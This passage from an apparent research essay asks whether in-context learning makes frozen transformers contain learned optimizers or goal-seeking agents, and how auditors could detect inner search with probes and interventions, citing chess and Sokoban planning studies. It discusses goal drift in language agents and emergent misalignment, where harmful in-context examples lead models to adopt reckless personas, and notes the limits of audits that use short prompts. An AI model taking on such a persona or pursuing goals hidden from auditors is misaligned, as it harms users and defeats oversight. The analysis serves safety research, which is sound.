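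The policy could still contain a search. A fixed function can compare many possible actions and choose the one with the highest predicted reward, as a chess program does without changing its code. A network with a fixed policy could therefore be a mesa-optimizer, but improvement after its weights are frozen is not enough to show that it is one.

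## Whether the in-context process has goals of its own

Even if a frozen transformer does contain an optimizer, with layers that reduce an in-context loss by gradient steps as in the small regression models, that optimizer might not be an agent. Fitting a line through ten points is a kind of optimization, but people who worry about learned optimizers mean systems that pursue goals in the world, such as getting money or staying switched on.

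### A loss over examples and a goal about the world

The in-context loss of the regression models depends on the examples and the slope the model fits to them. The examples are fixed before the forward pass begins, so the model can reduce the loss only by changing the slope. A goal about the world concerns what happens after the model produces its output, and the output can help bring it about.

For example, suppose a park publishes a model's daily forecasts of its visitor numbers. If the forecast is zero, people assume the park is closed and stay away. A system with the goal of keeping its future errors small would have a reason to forecast zero every day, because that forecast would always be right. A model that fits a line to past attendance has no such reason, since its loss covers only past days, which no forecast can change.

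Alignment researchers disagreed about how much this difference matters when they discussed von Oswald and colleagues' early results online. One accepted that the small transformers run an optimization process, but thought that most of the concern about optimizers didn't apply to them, because an optimizer has a reason to seek power only if its objective depends on real-world consequences, and squared error on a few examples does not. Another replied that the 2019 definition does not mention consequences, and that if only power-seeking systems counted as optimizers, gradient descent on a network's weights wouldn't count either.

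The reply is right about the definition, but the danger raised in the objection is real. As a further comment pointed out, the result weakens the argument that training is unlikely to produce any internal optimizer, but not the argument that training is unlikely to produce one that cares about consequences.

It is also doubtful whether the regression layers have an explicit objective. Some programs can take any loss and follow its gradient, but the attention layers compute one fixed formula that happens to be the gradient of a particular loss. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a gradient step of size 0.1 on the squared error moves the slope from 0 to 1.0. A step on the absolute error, $\sum_i |wx_i - y_i|$, would move it to 0.3, even if both targets doubled. The layer's output always doubles when the targets double, so no context can make it reduce the absolute error instead. A critic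 in the same discussion argued that if computing a fixed formula is enough to count as optimizing, every program is an optimizer, because one can always invent a function that is highest when the program does what it does.

One could require that an optimizer's objective be replaceable, but it isn't clear how easy replacing it would have to be. A transformer might switch between three losses depending on the prompt, or only when a researcher changes a number inside it. A thermostat also has a replaceable objective, since its owner can change the target temperature, but it does not search. The regression layers, by contrast, improve a fit step by step but contain no separate target that anyone could change.

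### Selection and control

Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* in response to the 2019 definition, which he thought covered only one of two kinds of optimization. A selection process can try many options and get feedback on each, and only the option it returns matters. Simulated annealing, for instance, repeatedly proposes a candidate, such as a set of weights for a network, and measures how good it is. A control process gets only one path through the world. A heat-seeking missile can't fly ten routes and keep the best one, and every turn affects where it can go next.

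The 2019 definition covers selection and excludes control. Demski was unsure this was right, because some controllers seem fairly agentic without searching. Plants achieve complicated things in complex environments with no explicit target. A guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and calculate its course from formulas. It would then represent an objective and model the world, but it would have no goal in the 2019 sense because it doesn't search. A chess program is also a controller, since each move it makes affects the game, but it chooses each move by an internal search. Demski considers this combination clearly agent-like, though he suspects that something less is enough for agency.

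The regression models are closer to selection, because their intermediate slopes have no effect outside the forward pass. Demski counts gradient descent as selection, so a stack of layers that takes several gradient steps would qualify. The mesa-layer, however, solves the least-squares problem directly, without trying candidates. Replacing gradient steps with a better solver can therefore remove the search without changing what the model is for, so the presence of a search is a poor guide to whether the model has a goal.

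The regression models do something like a search, but they hardly qualify as controllers, because their predictions don't affect the next example. In a bandit problem, the player's choices don't change the arms either, but Demski still classes it as control because the player keeps the winnings and losses from every pull. By this standard, the frozen bandit networks of 2016 were controllers, though they haven't been shown to search. A chess program looks like an agent because it combines search and control, and neither kind of model has been shown to do that.

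### Adapting to the effects of one's actions

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. This test does not require finding a search process inside the system.

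Their main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

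If $q$ falls to 0.1, the same choice succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that has learned of the change will choose left. It can learn this from repeated trials in which the cheese is usually on the left.

The test can also identify the goal. If the experimenters give out cheese wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means. The mouse adapts to changes in where the cheese is even if the cheese affects nothing else in the model, so the cheese is its goal.

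A regression layer with frozen weights fails this test. Suppose the people who use its predictions start paying for predictions that are 1 too high. The context contains no information about the payments, so the layer's predictions stay the same. They do change if the slope of the examples changes from 2 to −1, but that is a change in the layer's input rather than in the consequences of its outputs. Retraining on the new payments would change the predictions, but then the training process is adapting, not the layer.

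Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent only when it is taken together with its design process. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the reinforcement learning process as an agent but generally not the policy it produces, because a frozen policy cannot adapt.

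For in-context learning, this last step is too quick, because a network with frozen weights can still change its behaviour. Whether a frozen bandit network passes the test depends on what counts as a trial. If each pull is a trial, the policy is the arm the network currently favours. When the experimenters swap the payouts, the network can come to favour the other arm after some more pulls, so it can pass without retraining. If a whole problem of 100 pulls is a trial, the policy is the mapping from the record of past pulls to the next pull, which never changes. If the experimenters started charging for every win while still reporting wins as before, the network would keep seeking wins until they retrained it.

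Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the analyst includes. Abel and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue more generally that one can measure agency only relative to a frame of reference. But the bandit network has the same goal whichever trial the analyst chooses. Training made it seek reward, and its activations come to encode where the reward is.

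Whether the in-context process has its own goals matters for counting agents because Kenton and colleagues' procedure assigns decisions to different agents when those decisions serve separate objectives. In one of their examples, a reinforcement learning system has an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's objective is to follow the critic's advice, and the critic's is to minimize its squared prediction error, so the procedure finds two agents. An agent's objective can therefore be as limited as reducing prediction error, provided the system adapts its outputs to serve that objective. A less detailed model of the same system has only one agent.

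By this rule, the bandit network would probably count as one agent that adapts at two speeds, since training and in-context adaptation both serve the reward. This result is not decisive, because a person and a robot assistant who share a goal would also wrongly count as one agent. But the rule distinguishes agents by their objectives, regardless of how fast they adapt.

In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree with several dimensions, one of which is how fast a system adapts. A person can respond to cold weather within minutes by dressing warmly, whereas a species that evolves thicker fur needs many generations. MacDermott and colleagues also point out that people can teach language models some things in the prompt. On this view, speed describes how an agent adapts once we know that it adapts to the effects of its actions, but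 speed can't establish that there is an agent.

### Agency and the history of learning

Kenton and colleagues ask what a system would do if things were different, whereas Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, asks how it came to behave as it does. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that action is behaviour governed by thought. On Dretske's account, a system acts if it has an internal state that correlates with some feature of its environment, and has learned to produce a certain output in that state partly because of the correlation. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets these conditions, because its visual system has a state that correlates with red pellets, and the reward of eating them connects that state to pecking.

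Butlin objects that an image classifier also meets these conditions. Training links certain activations to the label "panda" because those activations correlate with pictures of pandas. But a classifier does not seem to pursue anything. He therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value. It must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and work to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

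Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, shows what this involves. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action it compares that estimate with the reward $R$ plus the estimated value of the best action in the new situation:

$$R + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for slightly less. Suppose one action earns 5 at once and then nothing, while another earns nothing but leads to a situation where the best action is worth 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an initial estimate of zero, the comparison for the second action gives $0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$. Its estimate rises, and with repetition it overtakes 5. The system comes to choose the second action for what it leads to.

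Butlin's account excludes the regression models because they are given the correct answer to each problem in training and their predictions do not affect their next inputs. He excludes language models trained only to predict text for the same reason. When these models generate text, their outputs do become inputs, so a later step can depend on an earlier word, but they were never trained to choose a word for its effect on later text. Butlin treats reinforcement learning differently, and most current chat models have had some.

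Butlin disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about frozen systems. He holds that a system trained by reinforcement learning remains an agent after its weights are frozen, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. He also says bandit solvers are generally not agents, because pulling an arm doesn't change the state of the environment. But this seems wrong for the eleven-armed bandit of Wang and colleagues, in which the trained network first pulled a poor arm that showed which arm was best. The pull affected the network's next input, and training on total reward taught the network to exploit that. If this makes the network an agent, that is because of the slow learning that shaped its weights, so we have no reason to count its fast adaptation as a second agent.

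In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin writes that systems that use a model of the environment to search ahead can do something it is reasonable to call acting for reasons. On this view, a system can be a minimal agent without search, but search gives it a higher grade of agency.

### Training a transformer to imitate a learner

Algorithm distillation is a harder case, because the trainer's objective differs from the apparent objective of the in-context process. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin and colleagues (2022) ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and recorded its observations, actions and rewards from its first attempts until it became skilled. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action in these records, much as a language model predicts the next word. After training, they froze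 the transformer's weights and gave it new tasks.

One set of tasks used a "dark room", a 9-by-9 grid with a hidden goal. The transformer was given its position and had to find the goal from the rewards. Each attempt started in the centre and lasted 20 steps, so checking the other 80 squares would take at least four attempts. To do well, the transformer had to use information from earlier attempts that was still in its context. It improved from one attempt to the next, and needed less experience than the algorithm it had learned from.

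The training loss here measures only how well the transformer predicts recorded actions. But if we count each attempt as a trial, the frozen transformer passes Kenton and colleagues' test with reward as its goal, because it learns to go to the new location when the experimenters move the goal square. Prediction error and reward are different objectives, so one could reasonably count two agents here, unlike in the bandit networks.

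Butlin's account suggests that the in-context process does not have goals of its own. He argues that a system trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner is not an agent, because its own learning did not respond to the results of its actions. The system in his example copies a finished policy, whereas algorithm distillation copies the process of learning one. Someone who believes there is a separate agent could therefore reply that the relevant learning happens in context, where the transformer does respond to the results of its actions. But Butlin also ties a system's goals to the effects for which learning preserved its features. Training preserved the transformer's weights because they predicted the recorded actions, whether or not those actions earned reward.

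For safety, a system's behavior matters more than how it learned that behavior. A transformer that finds new ways to get reward may do so where its trainers did not intend, even if it learned to seek reward by imitation. But its goal still depends on its training. The trainers chose records of an algorithm that sought reward, and if they had chosen records of one that avoided reward, the transformer would presumably avoid it too.

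### Scores in the prompt

Language models can use rewards without being specially trained to do so. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) gave models eight of their own earlier outputs for the same input, each with a score, and asked for a new output with a higher score. The tasks included reading comprehension (DROP) and school mathematics (GSM8K). In five open models with 4 to 70 billion weights, the probability of an earlier output tended to rise more the higher its score. The rank correlations between an output's score and the change in its probability ranged from 0.49 to 0.74 on these two tasks.

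When the researchers shuffled the scores among the outputs, the correlations fell to about zero. They conclude that the models respond to the numbers and not to the quality of the outputs. This follows if the near-zero figures are correlations with the original scores. If they are correlations with the shuffled scores, they are evidence against the conclusion, because models that followed the numbers would have followed the shuffled ones too. The researchers also set the activations at the score tokens to zero in certain late layers. This sharply weakened the link between scores and probabilities, which supports their conclusion more clearly.

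Kaneko and Baldwin compare this process to REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that makes each sampled output more or less probable depending on its reward. They construct weights with which linear attention performs a similar update. The key contains only the score $r_i$ and the value only the output's representation $y_i$, so the layer computes

$$h \leftarrow h + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, y_i$$

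where $h$ is the list of activations from which the model chooses its next output. The match with REINFORCE is exact only in a simplified model, and only if one first subtracts the average score. For instance, suppose two outputs have the representations (1, 0) and (0, 1) and scores of 80 and 60. The raw scores move $h$ towards both outputs, in the direction (80, 60). After subtracting the average, the direction is (10, −10), towards the better output and away from the worse one. The prompts in the experiments contained raw scores, and Kaneko and Baldwin claim only a structural analogy.

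They also fine-tuned models with one REINFORCE step on the same eight outputs and compared the resulting changes in probability with those caused by the prompt. The cosine similarity was above 0.45 for every model and task. But two sets of changes that each correlate at 0.7 with the scores, and are otherwise unrelated, will correlate at about 0.49 with each other. A similarity this large could therefore arise just because both methods make high-scoring outputs more likely, without any common mechanism.

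In all eight models tested, scores rose quickly and then levelled off over ten rounds in which each new output was scored and included in the next prompt. In Demski's terms this is selection, because the procedure proposes candidates, evaluates them and tries again. But most of the search takes place outside the activations. A separate program computes the scores, and the surrounding software stores the candidates and starts the next round. The model proposes the candidates, so the optimizer is the whole loop rather than the model alone.

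The goal in this experiment could come from the models' trained inclination to follow instructions, from the prompt's instruction to get a higher score, or from an aim that the process in the activations acquired on its own. The first two are enough to explain the results. If the models were told to get a lower score and complied, that would show that the high scores had been a means of following the instruction, as the mouse's position was a means of getting cheese. A process that had high scores as its own goal would resist the change. The results so far give no sign of such resistance, since the models were always told to seek the high scores that such a process would pursue anyway.

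### Drifting goals and bad examples

If a goal arose in the context and belonged to the in-context process, it should persist there against pressure. MacDermott and colleagues call a related property coherence and propose measuring it by how similar a system's goal is from one decision to the next. They noted that early language agents such as AutoGPT quickly went off course.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave each agent a goal in its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) and then put it in situations that favoured a competing goal. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. As the context grew, the models became more likely to continue patterns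 in the preceding text, and drift increased along with this tendency.

The agent that stayed on course was pursuing a goal that somebody had written in its prompt, and its persistence shows that training had made it good at following such instructions. Drift is no better evidence of an independent goal, because an agent could depart from its instructions either by acquiring a new objective or by copying its recent behaviour. The link between drift and pattern-matching favours copying. One could test this by changing the situation so that the recent behaviour no longer served the supposed new objective. An agent with that objective would change its behaviour, while one that was copying would carry on.

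Harmful examples in a prompt can affect a model's answers on unrelated topics. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin and colleagues (2025) filled prompts with harmful answers from one narrow area and then asked unrelated questions. With 64 examples, three frontier models gave broadly misaligned answers 2% to 17% of the time, and with 256 examples the rate reached 58% in the worst case. When asked to reason step by step, the models justified the harmful answer by adopting a reckless or dangerous persona in 67.5% of the misaligned reasoning.

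This looks more like a goal than drift does, because the change carries over to questions that the examples do not cover. But task location could also produce it. Suppose a model initially gives odds of 1 to 1,000 that the text comes from a reckless adviser, and each bad answer is 10% more likely from such an adviser than from a careful one. After 64 bad answers the odds are about 1 to 2, and after 100 they are almost 14 to 1. The model would then answer other questions as a reckless adviser would, since that is the most plausible continuation. Real models need not calculate this way, but this calculation shows how a narrow set of examples could have a broad effect without creating a new objective.

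A persona can still have goals, and a model that adopts one may act on them, especially if it has tools and many steps to use them. Single answers to unrelated questions don't show whether the model would change its methods if they stopped working. The persona also depends on the examples, so it normally disappears when they leave the context, unless the model has written it into notes or a memory file. A temporary objective can still be dangerous, but the danger comes from text that a trained policy interprets, and someone can remove that text.

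### The same speed without the same goal

A difference in speed is not enough to make an agent, even when the fast part does more than keep a running total, as momentum does. In the one-layer regression model, the weights stay frozen while the activations change with every context and carry out a gradient step. The model therefore has the difference in speed and, on a generous definition, an optimizer. But it does not adapt to the effects of its predictions, and nothing in its training taught it to. One can reject this counterexample only by counting the fit to past data as a goal, and then calling the process an agent adds little to calling it an optimizer.

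Algorithm distillation provides a comparison in which speed stays the same. Laskin and colleagues trained one transformer on records that included the early attempts from which a skill developed, and another only on records of the skilled behaviour. Both had frozen weights during testing, and their activations changed equally often, but only the first learned new tasks from reward. They differed in the behaviour they had learned to imitate, and measuring how fast their parts change would not distinguish them.

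## Detecting a learned optimizer when adaptation happens in context

An auditor cannot tell from the speed of a model's parts whether it contains an optimizer, and so needs other tests. The auditor can check whether a frozen model improves with examples, compare its outputs with those of a known algorithm, train probes to find the algorithm's intermediate quantities in the activations, change those quantities, or set tasks unlike the training data. The best evidence of planning inside a network has come from changing quantities in the activations of networks that play chess and the puzzle game Sokoban, but those networks were not learning in context.

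### Improvement after freezing

This test is the easiest to run, and nearly every capable language model would pass it, as GPT-3 did in 2020. Passing shows that the model gets useful information from its context, but not that it performs a search, since Laplace's rule for forecasting coin tosses would also pass without searching.

If 98 out of 100 models pass a test for in-context learning, the auditor still has to examine those 98. The auditor can't clear the other two either, because a system can search without learning. For example, a chess program that keeps no record of past games still compares moves before it plays one.

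### Matching outputs and sensitivities

Researchers can test an in-context learner by picking a candidate algorithm, such as least squares, running it on the same examples and comparing the predictions. A mismatch rules out the candidate, at least in that exact form. A match does not identify the algorithm, because different algorithms can compute the same function. For example, one program can add the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time, and another can calculate $n(n+1)/2$. They return the same sum for every $n$, but only the first goes through the numbers. Similarly, a table of stored answers can give the same results as any search over a finite set of situations.

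Comparing sensitivities to small changes in the input is stricter than comparing outputs. The functions $x$ and $x + 0.01\sin(100x)$ never differ by more than 0.01, yet the slope of the first is always 1, while the slope of the second varies between 0 and 2. But algorithms that compute exactly the same function have the same sensitivities, so this test can't distinguish their mechanisms. A match is also weaker evidence when researchers can adjust the candidate to fit, as they can with the ten parameters of GD++ in five-layer regression models.

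Networks that behave identically can use different mechanisms. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether a string of bits had so far contained an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find the units that carried the running answer, they copied the activations of a few units from a run on one string into a run on another, and checked whether the output followed the copied answer. Ten networks required copying two units, nineteen required three, and one required four.

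They also built a network with feedback loops and a chain without any that give the same outputs with the same probabilities at a chosen delay. Setting the input and observing only the output at that delay cannot tell the two apart, however many trials are run. Recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right one after about 17 trials.

A network's behaviour and size together can still rule out a complete lookup table. There are far more chess positions than any network has weights, so a strong chess network cannot have memorized the best move in each. But it might still rely on a large collection of rules of thumb, so researchers who wanted to know whether a chess network looks ahead had to examine its activations.

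### Finding quantities with probes

In the regression transformers, probes recovered estimates of the slope and other quantities that a least-squares method would need. A successful probe shows that a simple formula can recover the quantity from the activations. The formula may be doing much of the computation itself, so researchers usually train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights and compare the results.

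A harder problem is that the network may not use the quantity a probe recovers. Suppose one layer passes on two numbers, a fitted slope and the sum of the targets, and the next layer multiplies the sum by zero. A probe can recover the sum perfectly, but changing the sum would not change the network's prediction. Information about future outputs is not a sign of planning either. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, though counting in twos requires no plan.

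Rhyming couplets are a clear case in real language models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families the first line of a couplet and let them write the second. They trained probes to predict the second line's rhyming word from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes at the next position, which suggests that the models prepared a rhyme at the line break.

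Ma and Rui tested this by replacing the activations at the line break with activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line then ended in the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, depending on the layer. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect. Those models still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, even though a probe could detect the rhyme at the line break. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and Gemma's rate varied between 40% and 90% across pairs, but the difference between the models was large.

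### Changing the quantities

Ma and Rui's second step is an intervention. The two-layer regression example shows what this might look like for an in-context learner. The first layer predicts 3.0 and leaves errors of 1 and 2 on the examples, and the second layer uses these errors to add 1.5, which brings the prediction to 4.5. If a researcher doubles the errors in the activations, a model that uses them will add 3.0 and predict 6.0. If the prediction stays at 4.5, the errors were present but the model did not use them.

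Passing an intervention test shows that the altered quantity affects the output in the expected way. It doesn't show that the process optimizes, since changing a subtotal in a pocket calculator also changes the final sum, and a calculator doesn't optimize. To support a claim about planning, researchers have to intervene on something only a planner would be expected to use, such as its representation of a move it has not yet made.

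In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the neural network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero looks ahead. The engine normally combines this network with a separate search program, which they removed. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and chooses a move in one forward pass. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If the network looks ahead, the information stored at the h4 token should affect whether it plays the knight move.

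The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. They altered each board slightly, in a way that changed the strong network's choice but had little effect on the weaker one. Then they ran the strong network on the original board while replacing its activations for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered board. In layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move ends reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing it to the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

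They also found an attention operation that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting the single coefficient between those squares to zero reduced the log odds by over 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. Removing the operation's other 4,095 coefficients together had a much smaller effect. A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on a network with random weights.

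The three results support each other, but Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead, and they followed only one line of play. They distinguish look-ahead along a single line from search, which would compare several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported evidence that the same network considers more than one line and uses information up to seven moves ahead, though how it does this depends heavily on the position.

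Even a working look-ahead mechanism may not determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated which move the chess network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was apparently still working. The later layers increasingly favoured safe moves over aggressive ones. When the researchers pushed the activations against that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. An auditor who assumed that the look-ahead determined the output would have mispredicted the network's move in every puzzle.

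### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned the game by reinforcement learning. The network has no built-in model of how moves change the board, and it runs three rounds of computation before each move.

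The researchers trained small probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. During the early rounds of computation, these routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with another. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait for five moves at the start of a level.

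They then built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. To make it take the long one, they added the probes' vector for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long route. An attempt counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried vectors from probes with random weights.

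| Success rate (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's route, random probes | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random probes did surprisingly well at changing the player's route, and their success varied widely from one set to another, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the short route in any way. But the trained probes did much better in every layer, and much more consistently.

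In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. They found activation channels that each represent movement in one direction. Erasing what 59 such channels had stored from the previous step reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. The weights between the channels extend a route one square at a time. When a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and removes its last few steps, which lets another route replace it.

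This network comes closer to the 2019 definition of an optimizer than the regression models do, because it builds possible routes, drops those that fail and keeps the strongest. But neither it nor the chess network had to learn on a second timescale. Jenner and colleagues had adapted the chess network to see only the current board, so it had no earlier examples to learn from. The Sokoban network carries activations from move to move, but it uses them to hold its plan for a game whose rules never change.

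### Planning in language models

Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard for language models. They count a representation of a future word as a plan only if it causes the model to write that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. One of their tests uses the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an", the model has to factor in "accountant" before writing it.

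Of the five Qwen-3 models the researchers analysed most closely, only the largest, with 14 billion weights, reliably wrote "an" where it belonged. The two smallest always wrote "a". The researchers used auxiliary networks to split the activations into features that each represent roughly one concept, and found features for the planned word, such as "accountant". Setting these features to zero made "an" less probable, and multiplying them by five made it much more probable, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, which often got the article wrong.

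Hanna and Ameisen found little planning over longer distances. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line, the larger models ended the second line in the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words in between also changed, but they made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did. The models therefore kept track of the rhyme but did not choose earlier words to lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with Lindsey and colleagues' earlier finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyming word in advance and wrote a line to fit it.

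Planning increased with model size in these experiments, and the open models tested are smaller or older than today's strongest systems, so the weak results may not apply to those systems. The positive results are also limited, because choosing an article to fit a later noun requires very little planning.

### How much an intervention can establish

He and colleagues calculated how many trials a claim about a mechanism requires. Let $D^*$ be the average information that one trial provides for telling the real mechanism apart from the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false, given the best choice of interventions. To be sure of reaching a true conclusion while asserting a false one with probability at most $\alpha$, researchers need on average at least

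$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $D^* = 0.01$, that is about 300. If $D^*$ is zero, as it is for input-output trials on the two matched networks, no number of trials is enough.

In seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights, He and colleagues confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task. This result is compatible with *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which reports that several circuits can reproduce one network's behaviour and that several algorithms can pass causal tests on the same network. Researchers can establish that two attention operations carry an answer without showing that no other set does, or which algorithm the two belong to. An auditor can therefore better support a narrow claim, such as that changing one variable changes the route a model takes, than the claim that the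 model runs a particular search algorithm.

### Tasks outside the training distribution

In-context learners often do worse on unfamiliar tasks, but neither success nor failure on such tasks settles whether the learners contain an optimizer. The test is more useful when researchers can use a theory of the mechanism to predict what should go wrong. In the regression experiments, for example, they could predict that the false pairs would briefly raise the error.

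A theory of how a network works can also suggest how to repair it, as research on Sokoban shows. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a representation of the plan that predicted the network's actions about 50 steps ahead, and used what they had learned to extend the network to much larger levels. In later work on individual channels, Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the weights that extend routes by a factor of 1.4. A network trained on 10-by-10 boards could then solve a 40-by-40 level, because it could keep longer routes stable. This improvement is evidence that those weights are involved in planning.

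Each test can give the wrong answer in both directions when an auditor uses it to look for an inner optimizer.

| Test | Could pass without an optimizer | Could fail with one |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement after freezing | Laplace's rule | A chess program that remembers nothing between positions |
| Matching outputs and sensitivities | A table of the algorithm's answers | A search method that nobody has compared with the model |
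| Probes | A network that carries a quantity but ignores it | A network that stores the quantity in a form the probe cannot recover |
| Interventions | A calculator with a changed subtotal | A network with a second copy of the quantity elsewhere |
| Unfamiliar tasks | A fixed formula that holds for every task | Gradient descent with a step size too large for the new inputs |

### Whether training favours inner search

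These weaknesses would matter less if we could predict from theory which models contain a search. Hubinger and colleagues argued that varied tasks favour models that run their own search. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) applies the argument to next-word prediction as well as reinforcement learning. *Institutional AI* (2026) emphasizes that a short search program can produce very complex behaviour, so a preference for compact solutions would favour it over a long list of memorized responses.

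However, gradient descent moves the weights in whatever direction immediately reduces the loss, rather than choosing between finished programs, so it will build a search procedure only if the unfinished versions already reduce the loss. Developers also fix the number of weights before training, so training doesn't directly reward short programs. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is demanding to implement and that models may learn it only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce their loss.

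They also cite an argument by Bachmann and Nagarajan that ordinary language-model training reduces the pressure to plan. Suppose a model does not plan for "accountant" and gives "an" a probability of only 10%. Its loss on that word is $-\ln 0.1$, or about 2.3. But the training text contains "an", so the model can then predict "accountant" as well as if it had planned. When the model generates its own text, it will probably write "a" instead, and the mistake stays in the context.

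Training has produced planning in at least some networks, which answers these objections. The Sokoban network learned to plan from rewards, without examples of plans. The planning features in the mid-sized Qwen-3 models made the right article more likely even though those models often failed, which suggests that even a partly developed mechanism can reduce the loss. Training text also protects a model from having to continue from its own mistakes, but reinforcement learning, now common for chat models, removes that protection by training the model on its own outputs.

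The chess network is weaker evidence on this point because its developers trained it to imitate an engine that uses an external search. Sokoban rewards planning unusually strongly, and the Sokoban network's repeated rounds of computation make planning easier. Gradient descent can produce inner search, but an auditor can't determine whether a particular language model has it from either the argument from varied tasks or the objections to that argument.

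### What an audit can miss

An auditor who examines only a model's weights may discover that the model can pursue a goal stated in its context, but not what that goal will be. Two companies could use the same weights, one to answer customers and the other to trade shares, and each could put its objective in a system prompt or memory file that the auditor has never seen.

An audit with short prompts can also miss an objective because harmful examples affect a model's other answers more when the context contains many of them. In the earlier calculation about a reckless adviser, the odds after ten bad answers are only about 1 to 390, so an audit with prompts of that length would probably find nothing. An objective might also form gradually in a long context without anyone supplying it, for example as an agent adds to its own notes. No clear case is known, but an audit with short prompts could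 not find one.

The same limit applies to probes and interventions, because they describe the activations a model produces on prompts the researchers chose. As Cruz found with chess positions, a mechanism can behave very differently from one input to the next. Auditors should therefore run their tests on contexts as long as those in actual use, with the same tools and memory files. They should also read those contexts, since an objective written in plain language is much easier to find than one in the activations.

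Finding an optimizer would still leave its objective unknown because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* points out, that objective only has to agree with the training loss on the training data. Even the Sokoban interventions changed only how the network reached its goal: it took a longer route but still pushed the boxes onto the targets. To test the objective, researchers would have to find where the network represents the targets, move one of them in the activations while leaving the board unchanged, and see whether the routes lead to the new location.
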